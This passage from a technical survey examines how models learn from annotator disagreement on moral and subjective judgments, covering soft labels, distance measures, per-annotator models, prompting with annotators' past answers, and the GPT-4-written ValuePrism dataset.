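For example, the parameters (60, 40) and (0.6, 0.4) both give an average of 0.6 for "acceptable". With (60, 40), nearly all the plausible acceptance rates are between 50% and 70%, so the model predicts disagreement with high confidence. With (0.6, 0.4), most of the probability is near 0% or 100%, so the model predicts that people mostly agree, but which answer they agree on is uncertain. The chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers is 48% with (60, 40) and 24% with (0.6, 0.4). This difference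 matters for a system that has to decide whether to warn a user that an act is controversial.

The same mathematics describes what a researcher can learn from the votes. A uniform prior has parameters (1, 1) and treats every split as equally likely. Six votes for "acceptable" and four for "wrong" change the parameters to (7, 5). The estimated share of the population that finds the lie acceptable then averages $7/12 \approx 0.58$, and the true share has a 95% chance of being between roughly 0.31 and 0.83. There is a 27% chance that most of the population finds the lie wrong. If the votes were 60 to 40, the interval would shrink to about 0.50 to 0.69.

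A model can't learn this kind of doubt from items with only one vote each. When $N = 1$, the formula reduces to $\alpha_j/\alpha_0$, so multiplying every $\alpha_j$ by a hundred doesn't change the loss. The model needs items with at least two votes, because only these show whether people who judge the same act tend to agree.

The extra information didn't improve RoBERTa's predictions. On the development anecdotes, its cross-entropy was 1.027 with both the Dirichlet-multinomial loss and soft labels. Its F1 was lower with the Dirichlet-multinomial loss (0.296 compared with 0.346). But cross-entropy depends only on the average prediction, so these scores don't test whether the model's uncertainty was higher for the right stories. One could test this by checking how often the shares from large panels fall inside the model's predicted ranges.

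### Measuring the distance between distributions

Researchers also use simpler measures to compare a predicted distribution with a recorded one. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences, $\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$, and total variation distance is half of that. With two possible answers, total variation is the absolute difference between the predicted and recorded shares for either answer. The table compares the measures for a soft label of 0.6 "acceptable".

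| Predicted share | Loss with gold label | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Total variation | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 0.4 | 0.8 |

None of these measures takes the order of the answers into account. Suppose every annotator gives an act a 2 on a seven-point scale of wrongness. A model that predicts 3 for everyone and a model that predicts 7 for everyone both have a Manhattan distance of 2, the maximum, although the first is nearly right. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale with $C$ equally spaced points it is

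$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{n=1}^{C} \left|F_P(n) - F_Q(n)\right|,$$

where $F(n)$ is the total share of answers at or below point $n$. It gives the two models distances of 1 and 5.

The Learning with Disagreements competition used cross-entropy in its earlier editions. For 2025, Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it with Manhattan distance for unordered answers and Wasserstein distance for rating scales, citing earlier work that found several counterintuitive properties in cross-entropy. For example, a perfect prediction on an item split evenly between two answers has a loss of 0.69, while a poor prediction that gives only 0.6 probability to a unanimous answer has a loss of 0.51. The loss is also infinite when a model gives zero probability to an answer that even one annotator chose, so in practice the model's score depends on the small number the researcher uses in place of zero. KL divergence solves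 only the first of these problems.

The newer measures have a serious problem of their own when there are few votes. Suppose that 85% of a population finds an act acceptable, and a dataset records three randomly chosen votes. All three will be "acceptable" 61% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 0.85 will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.37 from the recorded shares, but a model that predicts 1.0, leaving out the minority entirely, will have a better average of 0.30. With three votes, predicting unanimity scores better than predicting the true share whenever more than about 79% of the population agrees. With cross-entropy, predicting the true share always gives the best average score, however few the votes.

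Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), who entered the competition, describe a related problem in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*. In one dataset, four annotators rate each pair of questions on an eleven-point scale, so at least seven points get no votes. They warn that measuring distance from so few votes may unfairly penalize smoother predictions that are arguably more plausible. They found that models tuned to give smoother predictions generally scored poorly.

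Cross-entropy or KL divergence is a sensible measure of how accurately a model predicts the population's judgments, and total variation is worth reporting alongside it because readers can interpret it directly. On a rating scale, Wasserstein distance is also worth reporting, preferably with enough votes per item to make the recorded shares reliable.

### Soft labels on non-moral tasks

Most of the newer evidence on soft labels comes from tasks with no moral content. Leonardelli and colleagues asked competitors to predict the spread of answers about sarcasm, irony, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The baseline in the table gives every item the most frequent distribution in the training data. Lower scores are better, but scores can't be compared across tasks.

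| Task | Measure | Best score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, six-point scale | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 |
| Irony, yes or no | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| Paraphrase, eleven-point scale | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Inference, several answers allowed | Manhattan, adapted | 0.233 | 0.595 |

The largest improvements are on paraphrase and inference, where the same four people labelled every item and the test sets have just 50 items each. Irony is more like a typical moral dataset, with about five votes per item on average from a pool of 506 annotators. The winning system's predictions for irony were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Some error is unavoidable with so few votes. When five people from an evenly divided population vote, even someone who knew the true shares would be off by 19 points on average. The organisers didn't estimate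 a best possible score like the one for Scruples, so it's hard to say how much room for improvement remains.

The competition compared whole systems that differed in many ways. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of soft labels in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They trained the same small classifier on majority labels and on soft labels, using fixed representations of the text or images from larger models. They repeated each comparison ten times, on textual inference, politeness ratings, and photographs that people find hard to categorise.

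Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on all three tasks. KL divergence fell by 13% on inference (from 0.367 to 0.319), 16% on politeness (from 0.430 to 0.361) and 32% on photographs (from 0.596 to 0.406). The paper gives the average reduction as 32%, but its results average about 20%. Accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on inference and hardly changed on the other two tasks.

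Singh and colleagues also measured whether the models were more uncertain on items where annotators disagreed more. On inference, the correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Even then, the model's uncertainty only weakly indicated which items divide people, although each item had 100 votes. Singh and colleagues conclude that the annotators' distribution is the ground truth when people legitimately disagree, but their experiments support only the narrower claim that it is a better target for predicting how annotators will answer.

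When votes are scarce, how they are presented to the model can matter. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained models on photographs with about 50 votes each. Soft labels and single votes gave almost the same cross-entropy (0.510 and 0.505), and both were far better than majority labels (0.728). With only five votes per photograph, single votes did slightly better than soft labels (0.560 compared with 0.586). The difference tended to be larger where the five votes were less representative of the full set. Single votes may help because the labels keep changing, which makes it harder for the model to memorise a misleading split.

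This could be useful for moral datasets, which often have five to eight votes per item, but the evidence is weak. The experiment with few votes used only five training runs per setting, and no single comparison was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It also used photographs, so the result may not carry over to moral anecdotes.

Some of the apparent benefit of soft labels can come from collecting better labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects in image recognition by first replacing the original labels with a new majority vote, then replacing the majority vote with soft labels. On the more ambiguous of two datasets, the second step raised accuracy by a further 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points. The benefit was smaller on the clearer dataset, as one would expect if soft labels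 help by describing real ambiguity.

Soft labels don't always improve a model's top answer. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), a model identifying the emotions in a text had an F1 of 0.616 with hard labels and 0.607 with soft labels that took each emotion's intensity into account. However, the model fit the annotators' vote shares substantially better with the soft labels. The study's hard labels weren't majority votes, since they marked an emotion as present if even one annotator chose it.

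### Finding the contested items

Among the recent studies, detecting sexism is the task closest to moral judgment. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment, and all three agreed on 65.9% of them. The annotators worked from a written definition of sexism, so they judged whether a comment fitted the definition, not whether it was wrong to write it. Their answers could still depend on their moral views, for example when a comment gave religious advice about how women should dress.

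The researchers trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on majority labels and on soft labels. Averaged over the two models and three dialects, F1 was 0.751 with either kind of label, while Manhattan distance fell slightly with soft labels, from 0.508 to 0.486. In the individual comparisons, most of the changes in distance were too small to distinguish from chance.

The averages combine two opposite effects. In seven of eight comparisons, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments, those where the three annotators disagreed. In six of the eight, they moved predictions further from the annotators' judgments on unanimous comments. The same pattern would appear if the models had just become less confident on all comments.

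A model that had learned what people disagree about would be less confident on contested comments than on unanimous ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested this by measuring how often, given a random comment of each kind, the model's prediction was closer to an even split on the contested one. Guessing would give 50%. Models trained on soft labels scored 60–66%, compared with 58–65% for majority labels and 59–60% for a simple method based on word frequencies. AraBERT with soft labels marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested when only 25% were.

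This study aimed only to predict what three particular people said. If the aim had been to predict how a dialect's speakers in general would judge a comment, having only three annotators might excuse part of this failure. If 90% of speakers would call a comment sexist, three chosen at random will disagree about it 27% of the time and be unanimous the rest. Two comments that divide the population in the same way can therefore end up on opposite sides of the contested line, and no model could predict which one would be contested. A prediction of 0.9 on a unanimous comment also counts as an error here, even if it describes the population perfectly.

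Bazaid and Zubiaga asked OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.6 Terra how many of the three annotators would call each comment sexist. Its Manhattan distance on the combined test set was 0.398, better than the 0.467 it got when asked for a plain yes or no, and the 0.453 for AraBERT with soft labels. Four language models built mainly for Arabic did clearly worse than AraBERT, with distances of 0.65 or more on either question. On most of the test sets, GPT-5.6 Terra was no better than the word-frequency method at identifying the contested comments.

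The choice of measure can also change which system ranks highest. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition on sexism in English and Spanish tweets, in which the team that ranked first against majority labels came 14th to 16th when the organisers scored systems against the distribution of answers. In the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, the three highest-ranked systems for soft labels predicted each annotator's answer and then counted the predicted answers, instead of predicting the distribution directly.

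## Modelling each annotator separately

A soft label records how many people gave each answer, but not which people. Suppose ten annotators judge "skipping my cousin's wedding to finish a work project" and "reporting my brother to the police for shoplifting". Each act gets five votes of "wrong", so both items get a soft label of 0.5. The objectors could be the same five people each time, two groups with nobody in common, or two groups that overlap only by chance.

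| Who objects | Object to both acts | Object to one | Object to neither | Chance of guessing someone's second answer from their first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same five people | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| Two groups with nobody in common | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Chance overlap, on average | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 50% |

If the same five people object to both acts, they may share a belief that family comes first. A model trained on soft labels gets the same targets in all three cases, so it can't learn the difference. An annotator model can learn it from the record of who gave which answer.

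### Heads, layers and vectors

Most annotator models combine a shared part, which reads the text, with a small part for each person. Xu and Jurgens describe the common structure. An encoder, usually a pretrained language model such as BERT, turns item $i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$. Each annotator $j$ has a *head*, a small classifier that turns those numbers into probabilities $p^{(j)}(y \mid x_i)$ for that person's answer to the text $x_i$. Training minimises

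$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\, p^{(j)}(y \mid x_i)\big),$$

where $A_i$ is the set of people who labelled item $i$, $y_{ij}$ is the answer annotator $j$ gave, and $\ell$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy. An answer from annotator 3 adjusts the encoder and annotator 3's head, but no other head. Everyone's answers therefore help the model read the text, while their disagreements remain separate.

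Modelling annotators separately is an older idea than today's language models. Cohn and Specia treated annotators as related prediction tasks in 2013, and Rodrigues and Pereira's CrowdLayer gave each annotator a small trainable layer in 2018. In 2022, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran put one head per annotator on a shared encoder for subjective labelling tasks. Bazaid and Zubiaga later used the same design to label sexism in Arabic text.

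One could also train a completely separate classifier for each annotator. Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Perspectives in Play* for hate speech, abusive language, irony and political stance, then merged the predictions into a majority label. The merged predictions had a lower F1 than a model trained on soft labels in all eight comparisons. In four of the eight, their scores are what a system would get by giving every text the most common label. BERT trained on majority labels had the same problem on two of the datasets, so separate classifiers may not be the only cause. The comparison covers only the merged label, not how well each classifier predicted its own annotator.

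Even with a shared encoder, heads can be too large for datasets with many annotators. BERT represents a text with 768 numbers, so a head that chooses between three labels has 2,307 parameters, far more than someone's 40 answers can determine. *Embedding* models instead give annotator $j$ a short vector $e_j$ and use one shared function $\phi$ for everybody:

$$p(y_{ij} \mid h_i, e_j) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\phi(h_i, e_j)\big).$$

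Annotators who answer alike tend to get similar vectors, so the model can use one annotator's answers to help predict another's. Xu and Jurgens note that this works for thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items. Many models also use *partial pooling*, which treats each annotator's parameters as drawn from a distribution shared by the whole group. The estimate for an annotator with ten answers then stays close to the group average, while the estimate for one with thousands can be far from it.

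### The Annotator Layer study

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) built an annotator model for moral language in 35,108 tweets. Twenty-three trained annotators had labelled the tweets, and usually three or four of them labelled each one. They marked which of five "moral foundations" a tweet expressed (care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and purity/degradation) and whether it expressed the virtue or the vice.

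The task is to identify the moral concern a text expresses, not to judge whether an act is right. Two annotators may both condemn what a tweet describes but disagree about whether it concerns harm or cheating. Two others may both label a tweet "betrayal" even though only one of them thinks anyone did wrong.

Ren and colleagues trained a separate model for each foundation, with three possible labels: virtue, vice and absent. In the simpler version, BERT's numbers $h_i$ for tweet $i$ give three shared scores, and the *Annotator Layer* adds three numbers that belong to annotator $j$:

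$$l_i = W h_i + b, \qquad l'_{ij} = l_i + B_j.$$

$W$ and $b$ are the same for all annotators, and $B_j$ is annotator $j$'s bias towards or away from each label. Softmax turns the adjusted scores $l'_{ij}$ into probabilities. A penalty on the squared length of the average bias, $\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_j B_j \right\rVert^2$ for $N$ annotators, keeps that average close to zero, so the shared scores describe a typical annotator. The layer has only 69 parameters, three for each of 23 annotators.

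In the invented example below, the shared scores favour "absent". Adding one annotator's bias changes the prediction to "virtue", and adding another's makes "absent" more likely.

| | Virtue | Vice | Absent | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scores | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | Absent (43%) |
| Annotator A's bias | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | |
| A's adjusted scores | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | Virtue (50%) |
| Annotator B's bias | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | |
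| B's adjusted scores | −0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | Absent (54%) |

A's and B's biases don't change from tweet to tweet, so the odds of "virtue" over "absent" are about 4.5 times as high for A as for B, whatever the tweet is about. The model can represent one annotator finding loyalty more readily than another, but not one finding it mainly in praise of the police and another mainly in praise of protesters.

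The larger version can, because each annotator has their own way of weighing the content of a tweet. It compresses BERT's output to 256 numbers, $z_i$, and calculates

$$l'_{ij} = W_{a_j} z_i + b_{a_j},$$

where annotator $a_j$ has a personal table of weights $W_{a_j}$ and a personal bias $b_{a_j}$. This takes 771 parameters per person.

Ren and colleagues compared both versions with BERT trained on the same individual answers but without information about who gave them. They split the tweets into five parts and tested on each in turn, keeping all the labels for a tweet in the same part so that no answer about a test tweet was used in training. The table shows macro F1, the average F1 over the three labels, on a scale of 0 to 100.

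| Foundation | BERT alone | Bias per annotator | Linear layer per annotator | Gain from BERT alone to linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

BERT alone gives each tweet a single answer, so it mispredicts at least one annotator whenever they disagree. Some improvement was therefore almost guaranteed, but ten points is a lot. The largest gain was on purity as a virtue, where the linear layer raised F1 from 33.5 to 60.0. On "absent", which BERT already predicted well, scores rose by only one to three points.

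Authority and purity gained the most. Ren and colleagues connect this to a finding in psychology that people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness, while fewer endorse authority, loyalty and purity. Their annotators also agreed less about those three. However, those three are the rarest labels, marked as present in 9–14% of answers, compared with 19–20% for care and fairness. Information about which annotators use a rare label freely may improve a model's predictions even if the annotators' moral views hardly differ.

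### What the layer learned

The biases are easy to inspect, since each is three numbers. Annotators 5 and 6, who had labelled similar tweets, both leaned towards "harm" and away from "care". On fairness, however, annotator 5 leaned towards "absent", while annotator 6 leaned towards the virtue. Annotators 7 and 8 favoured "absent" on both foundations. A single score for how readily someone sees morality in a tweet would not capture the difference between annotators 5 and 6.

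Ren and colleagues also tried replacing the learned biases with a simple ratio. For each annotator and label, they divided the share of that person's answers that used the label by the share of all annotators' answers that used it. Performance was comparable. They argue that the learned biases still contain more information than the ratios, because the two sets of numbers mostly agreed in direction but differed considerably in size. They may be right, but if the ratios predict people's answers about as well, the improvement from 62.6 to 66.8 is not evidence that the model learned more than how often each person uses each label.

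A fixed habit can't explain the further gain with the linear layer. The layer responds to the content of a tweet, so it could be learning how someone interprets moral language. It could also be learning that the person labels one topic more freely than another, perhaps because they were tired or had received new instructions by the time they got to it. Comparing the layer with a count of each person's labels within each topic would help distinguish these explanations.

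The linear layer did much worse when the researchers needed one answer per tweet. They averaged the predicted probabilities for all 23 modelled annotators and chose the most likely label. Against the aggregated human label, the bias version performed about as well as BERT trained on aggregated labels, but the linear version scored substantially lower. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the many annotators who had never labelled anything like the tweet. The human label also came from only three or four people, so even perfect predictions for all 23 would sometimes give a different label.

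They conclude that a high score on aggregated labels can hide large differences between people. The drop in performance also suggests that a model can predict someone's labels well on familiar topics without learning a moral outlook that carries over to new ones. If a system needs a single answer, its designers must still decide which modelled annotators to include and how to combine their predictions, for example by choosing a jury.

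### Prompting with past answers

A large language model can imitate an annotator without training if the prompt contains examples of that person's answers. Ignatev and colleagues did this in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, giving the model ten of the annotator's past answers followed by the new item. They compared two ways of choosing the ten. One picked items similar to the new one, with a penalty for examples that resembled each other. The other matched how often the annotator used each label.

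Choosing between similar items and matched labels made little difference to individual predictions. GPT-4o's error rate on irony was 29.4% with similar items and 30.0% with matched labels, against 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 did worse than that baseline, with error rates of 37.5% or more. Ignatev and colleagues attribute this to weak support for some of the nine languages.

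The models were good at reproducing how people used a rating scale. In the paraphrase task, annotators rated how close two questions were in meaning from −5 to 5. One of the four often gave unrelated questions a 0 where the others chose a negative number. The models reproduced this, and never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. They did worse on texts that looked straightforward but divided people, often predicting unanimous agreement. In an example given by Ignatev and colleagues, somebody reminisces about the days when a rupee was made of silver, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators called the reply ironic.

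Asking a model for several annotators' answers at once is a different task. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) asked four open models to consider different perspectives on offensive texts and, in one condition, to list individual labels such as 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. They found the approach workable without examples, but adding examples often failed to bring out the full range of human judgments. If the prompt has no examples, the list amounts to a soft label written as individual votes, because none of its labels is a prediction about a known person.

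### How well models predict individuals

The same competition scored teams on predicting each annotator's answers, using the four tasks from its soft-label contest. For yes-or-no answers and inference, Leonardelli and colleagues measured the share of wrong predictions, adapting this measure for inference because annotators could choose several labels. For rating scales, they measured the average distance between predicted and actual ratings as a fraction of the scale's range. The baseline always predicts the most frequent answer.

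| Task | Annotators | Best score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, six-point scale | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase, eleven-point scale | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference, several answers allowed | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The scores for paraphrase and inference are impressive, but each annotator for those tasks had labelled the whole dataset, and the best systems also used the annotators' written explanations. On irony, the task most like an ordinary moral dataset, the best system mispredicted 29% of answers and was the only one significantly better than the baseline.

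Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made irony difficult. But the improvement was larger for sarcasm, which had even more annotators and fewer answers from each (about 37, compared with about 186 for irony). Sarcasm's six-point scale may leave more room for personal habits that are easy for a model to learn, such as avoiding the extremes.

The results on Arabic sexism were also mixed. For each dialect, Bazaid and Zubiaga used a shared encoder with a separate head for each of the three annotators, then estimated the annotators' split by counting how many heads predicted "sexist". The Manhattan distance between the estimated and real splits averaged 0.470 over both encoders and all three dialects, slightly better than the 0.486 for soft labels. But the heads tended to agree, and their average probabilities were no better than soft labels at identifying the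 comments that divided annotators.

Counting predicted answers can exaggerate agreement. If each of three people has a 60% chance of calling a comment sexist, the best prediction for each is "sexist", and counting those predictions gives a unanimous verdict. If they answer independently, all three will say "sexist" only 22% of the time. Averaging the predicted probabilities gives 0.6, a better soft label.

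Bazaid and Zubiaga also gave language models eight of one annotator's labels and asked them to judge as that person would. Compared with asking for a plain verdict, this reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate on individual answers in Saudi and Egyptian Arabic, but raised it from 20.6% to 23.7% in Moroccan Arabic, where the annotators differed most. Four models built mainly for Arabic did worse with the personal examples in nine of 12 comparisons.

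Eight labels may be too few. The researchers matched the examples to how often each annotator used the "sexist" label, which ranged from 33% to 55% for the Moroccans. Out of eight examples, about three were labelled "sexist" for the most lenient annotator and about four for the strictest, so their prompts contained nearly the same mix of labels.

No annotator model can be perfect, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. On the controversial kidney-allocation comparison, even a model that always predicted each participant's usual choice would have got 14% of their answers wrong.

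### Demographics and individual history

A model can also use an annotator's age, gender or nationality, either instead of their past answers or alongside them. It could then make predictions about people who have never labelled anything. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that gender, race and political attitudes affect judgments of hate speech and toxicity. For less socially charged tasks, such as sentiment or textual inference, demographic differences don't consistently explain how people answer.

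A real difference between groups may be useless for predicting individual judgments. Suppose that 60% of women and 50% of men would accept the lie about the speech, and that half of the annotators are women. Always guessing "acceptable" is right 55% of the time. Knowing each annotator's gender doesn't raise this accuracy, because "acceptable" is the best guess for women and as good as any other for men. The difference would still matter to someone comparing women's and men's soft labels.

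Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this by fine-tuning language models to predict how individuals perceive texts. Adding gender, age, race and education didn't significantly improve the predictions, while training on the individuals' own annotations improved them by a relatively large margin. The study used only the four attributes that all its datasets recorded, so it didn't test religion or political outlook, which might do better on moral questions.

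The competition produced mixed evidence on whether demographic information helps. The winning team, Opt-ICL, fine-tuned a language model and filled each prompt with as many of the annotator's past answers as would fit. In tests that removed parts of the system, these examples accounted for large gains, while demographic information made almost no difference. But the McMaster team found that demographic information improved its RoBERTa system, with the largest gains from nationality and ethnicity.

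These results are compatible, because McMaster measured what demographics add to its own system, not whether they add anything to a good record of past answers. Its full system was no better than the most-frequent-answer baseline on irony or inference, although it clearly beat the baseline on sarcasm and paraphrase. When a dataset has only four annotators, their age, gender, nationality and education may also be enough to tell them apart, so a model could use these details to identify individuals without learning anything about the groups. The twinhter team found that information about annotators helped more on datasets with few annotators, which fits this explanation.

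When a researcher has an annotator's past answers, they are a better input than demographic information. Demographic information may still be worth trying for an annotator with no past answers, but predictions based on it should stay close to the overall distribution unless there is evidence that the groups differ on that kind of item.

### New people and unshared items

Heads and vectors exist only for annotators whose answers were in the training data. In the competition, every annotator in the test sets had also appeared in training, and Bazaid and Zubiaga didn't test their models on new annotators either. Good scores in these studies therefore don't show that a model could predict a new user's judgments.

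A system could adapt to a new annotator by first asking them to label a few items. Ren and colleagues cite 2024 work by Golazizian and others on this approach. The system needs more labels when the answers of interest are rare. Annotators marked purity as present in about 9% of their answers about the tweets, so 50 labels from a new person would include only about five examples of it.

A different problem arises when annotators have no items in common. Some of the 23 tweet annotators never labelled the same tweets as others, so a model can't easily distinguish a generous annotator from a set of tweets full of moral language. Imagine that one group labelled only tweets about a hurricane, and nobody else did. For any constant $c$,

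$$(l_i - c) + (B_j + c) = l_i + B_j,$$

where $l_i$ and $B_j$ are now the score and the bias for a single label, such as "virtue". Raising the whole group's bias by $c$ and lowering the score of every hurricane tweet by $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The data can't determine whether the group sees virtue everywhere or the tweets really are more virtuous. The penalty on the average bias doesn't solve this, because the other group's biases can move in the opposite direction to keep the average at zero.

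Comparisons within a group are safer, so Ren and colleagues chose annotators 5 to 8 to compare across foundations. Dataset builders could largely avoid the problem by having every annotator label the same small set of items.

### Habits, moral views and privacy

An annotator may choose "absent" because they see no moral concern in a tweet, read the instructions strictly, or default to it when unsure. All three produce the same bias. Ren and colleagues suggest that the learned biases reveal types of annotator that could be used to categorise people in general. This goes well beyond their evidence, since counting labels worked about as well as learning the biases.

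Careless workers make the problem worse. An annotator model treats a person's labelling habits as a point of view, whereas MACE, which scores annotators by how well they fit a single true label, treats them as spam. Someone who always clicks the same answer is the easiest annotator to predict, so a model's accuracy on individuals can rise as annotator quality falls. Researchers therefore still need to check for carelessness before interpreting a head or a vector as a perspective.

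A stronger test would compare the learned parameters with another measure of what the annotators believe. The tweet dataset's creators recorded their annotators' political ideology and answers to a moral foundations questionnaire, but Ren and colleagues didn't have access to them. If the bias towards purity that the model learned for an annotator matched that person's questionnaire answers, it would be much more plausible that the model had learned part of a moral outlook.

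The better such a model works, the more it reveals about the annotators. A soft label mixes each annotator's answers with everyone else's, but a head or vector profiles one person, and the model can use it to predict their views on questions nobody asked them. Removing names may not protect annotators in a small group. Each dialect in the Arabic sexism dataset had two male annotators and one female, so anyone who learned which identifier belonged to the woman could read all of her judgments about marriage, religion and dress. People who agree to label comments for an hourly wage may not have agreed to be modelled individually, and researchers should ask them separately before training or releasing such a model.

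## Listing the values that bear on a situation: ValuePrism and Kaleido

An annotator model may correctly predict that annotator 3 would call the lie about the speech wrong, but it gives only the verdict, not the reason for it. Annotator 3 might object to any lie, or might think this friend needs to hear the truth before her next speech. A soft label doesn't record reasons either.

A dataset can also label an act with a list of considerations for and against it, rather than with who approves of it. Each consideration has a *relevance*, which is whether it bears on the act at all, and a *valence*, which is whether it supports or opposes the act. Kindness is relevant to the lie and supports it, honesty is relevant and opposes it, and punctuality is irrelevant. Two people can accept every entry and still reach opposite verdicts because they weigh the entries differently.

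*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ValuePrism, a large dataset of values, rights and duties that bear on particular situations, and Kaleido, a model trained on it. Value pluralism inspired the work, but the paper takes no firm stance on whether it is true. A *value* is a good or ideal that people pursue, such as happiness or justice. A *right* is a claim that someone has against others, such as the right not to be harmed. A *duty* is something a person owes to others or to society, such as telling the truth.

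### How GPT-4 wrote the entries

Sorensen and colleagues drew the situations from 1.3 million queries that people had entered into the public Delphi demo. They used a language model, Flan-T5, to discard queries that didn't describe an action or had nothing to do with morality, and a keyword search to remove questions. They also reduced the large share of toxic and sexual material. The remaining 31,000 situations reflect what visitors thought to enter into a system that makes moral judgments. The largest cluster contains 732 variations on stealing bread to relieve hunger. Another has 62 about lying to friends, mostly to protect their feelings.

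GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote everything else. The prompt defined values, rights and duties and asked for all the potentially relevant ones that people may hold, including conflicting ones. For each entry, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation and gave a valence of "supports", "opposes" or, if the consideration could go both ways, "either". Its entries for "robbing for eating" are below.

| Type | Supports | Opposes |
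|---|---|---|
| Values | Survival; well-being | Security; justice |
| Rights | Right to food | Right to property |
| Duties | Duty to survive | Duty to respect others' property; duty to uphold the law |

The full dataset contains 97,700 values, 49,000 rights and 71,600 duties, about seven entries per situation. The 97,700 values share only 4,200 names.

Sorensen and colleagues give two reasons for using a model. The first is their informal impression that GPT-4 often listed more considerations than they did, though their own lists were more accurate. The second is cost, since generating the whole dataset came to $1,043.80, while paying people to check a tenth of it came to $4,680.

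Because GPT-4 wrote the entries, it is unclear whose values the dataset contains. The prompt asked about values "people may hold", but nobody sampled any people, so the entries show which considerations GPT-4 associates with a situation. If its training data contains little discussion of an act from the standpoint of a small religious community, that community's considerations may be missing or appear only as an outsider would phrase them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the data may be limited to the values of majority groups. They also present the dataset partly as a way to find out which values a language model already contains, and GPT-4's authorship is not a defect for that purpose.

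### The quality check

To check the entries' quality, the researchers had three crowdworkers review GPT-4's output for each of about 3,000 situations. All three marked 91% of the entries as good and 87% of the valences as correct. The standard was deliberately lenient. A good entry had to be relevant, make sense and be something a person could reasonably think, even if the annotator disagreed with it.

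Individual annotators approved 97% of the entries, and all three approved 91%, which is the share expected if each had rejected 3% at random ($0.97^3$). Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.04. A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that when one annotator rejected an entry, a second rejected it only about 7% of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues correctly point out that kappa is often low when nearly all the answers are the same. The high approval rate is still good evidence that few entries seemed absurd to the annotators. But the annotators hardly agreed on which entries were bad, so their answers are of little use for removing them. We also can't tell from the check whether annotators approved entries carefully or clicked "yes" out of habit, and the instructions included a reassurance that it was fine to come across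 no bad examples.

The same form had a box for reporting a missing value, right or duty, and crowdworkers suggested one 0.35% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that people found it hard to think of anything GPT-4 had missed. But writing a new entry takes more effort than leaving a box empty, and the crowdworkers had just read a list that looked complete.

In a second study, participants answered a separate question about whether any of their own opinions or perspectives were missing from the list, and 30% of the time they reported one. This figure probably overstates the gaps, since many answers were only "yes" or didn't fit the framework. One participant wrote "Take care of orphan is not wrong", which is a verdict rather than a value, right or duty. But the two studies' results differ too much for the 0.35% to support a claim that the lists are nearly complete.

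### Whose values the lists represent

The second study was mainly about representation. Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people in the United States, trying to include members of marginalized groups. Participants marked whether they personally agreed with each entry for 100 situations. They agreed 81% of the time, less than in the quality check, which hadn't asked for personal agreement.

The researchers then ran 32 tests for differences in agreement and in reported missing perspectives by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective (p = 0.021), and straight people were less likely (p = 0.029). Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 32 tests, and neither remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

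This null result doesn't prove that ValuePrism represents all these groups equally well, because many of the groups were tiny. Only seven participants were Jewish, three were Hindu and two were Muslim. One larger group, the 35 bisexual participants, reported a missing perspective 57% of the time, compared with 29% for straight participants. With dozens of groups to compare, this gap may be due to chance, but it isn't evidence of equal representation.

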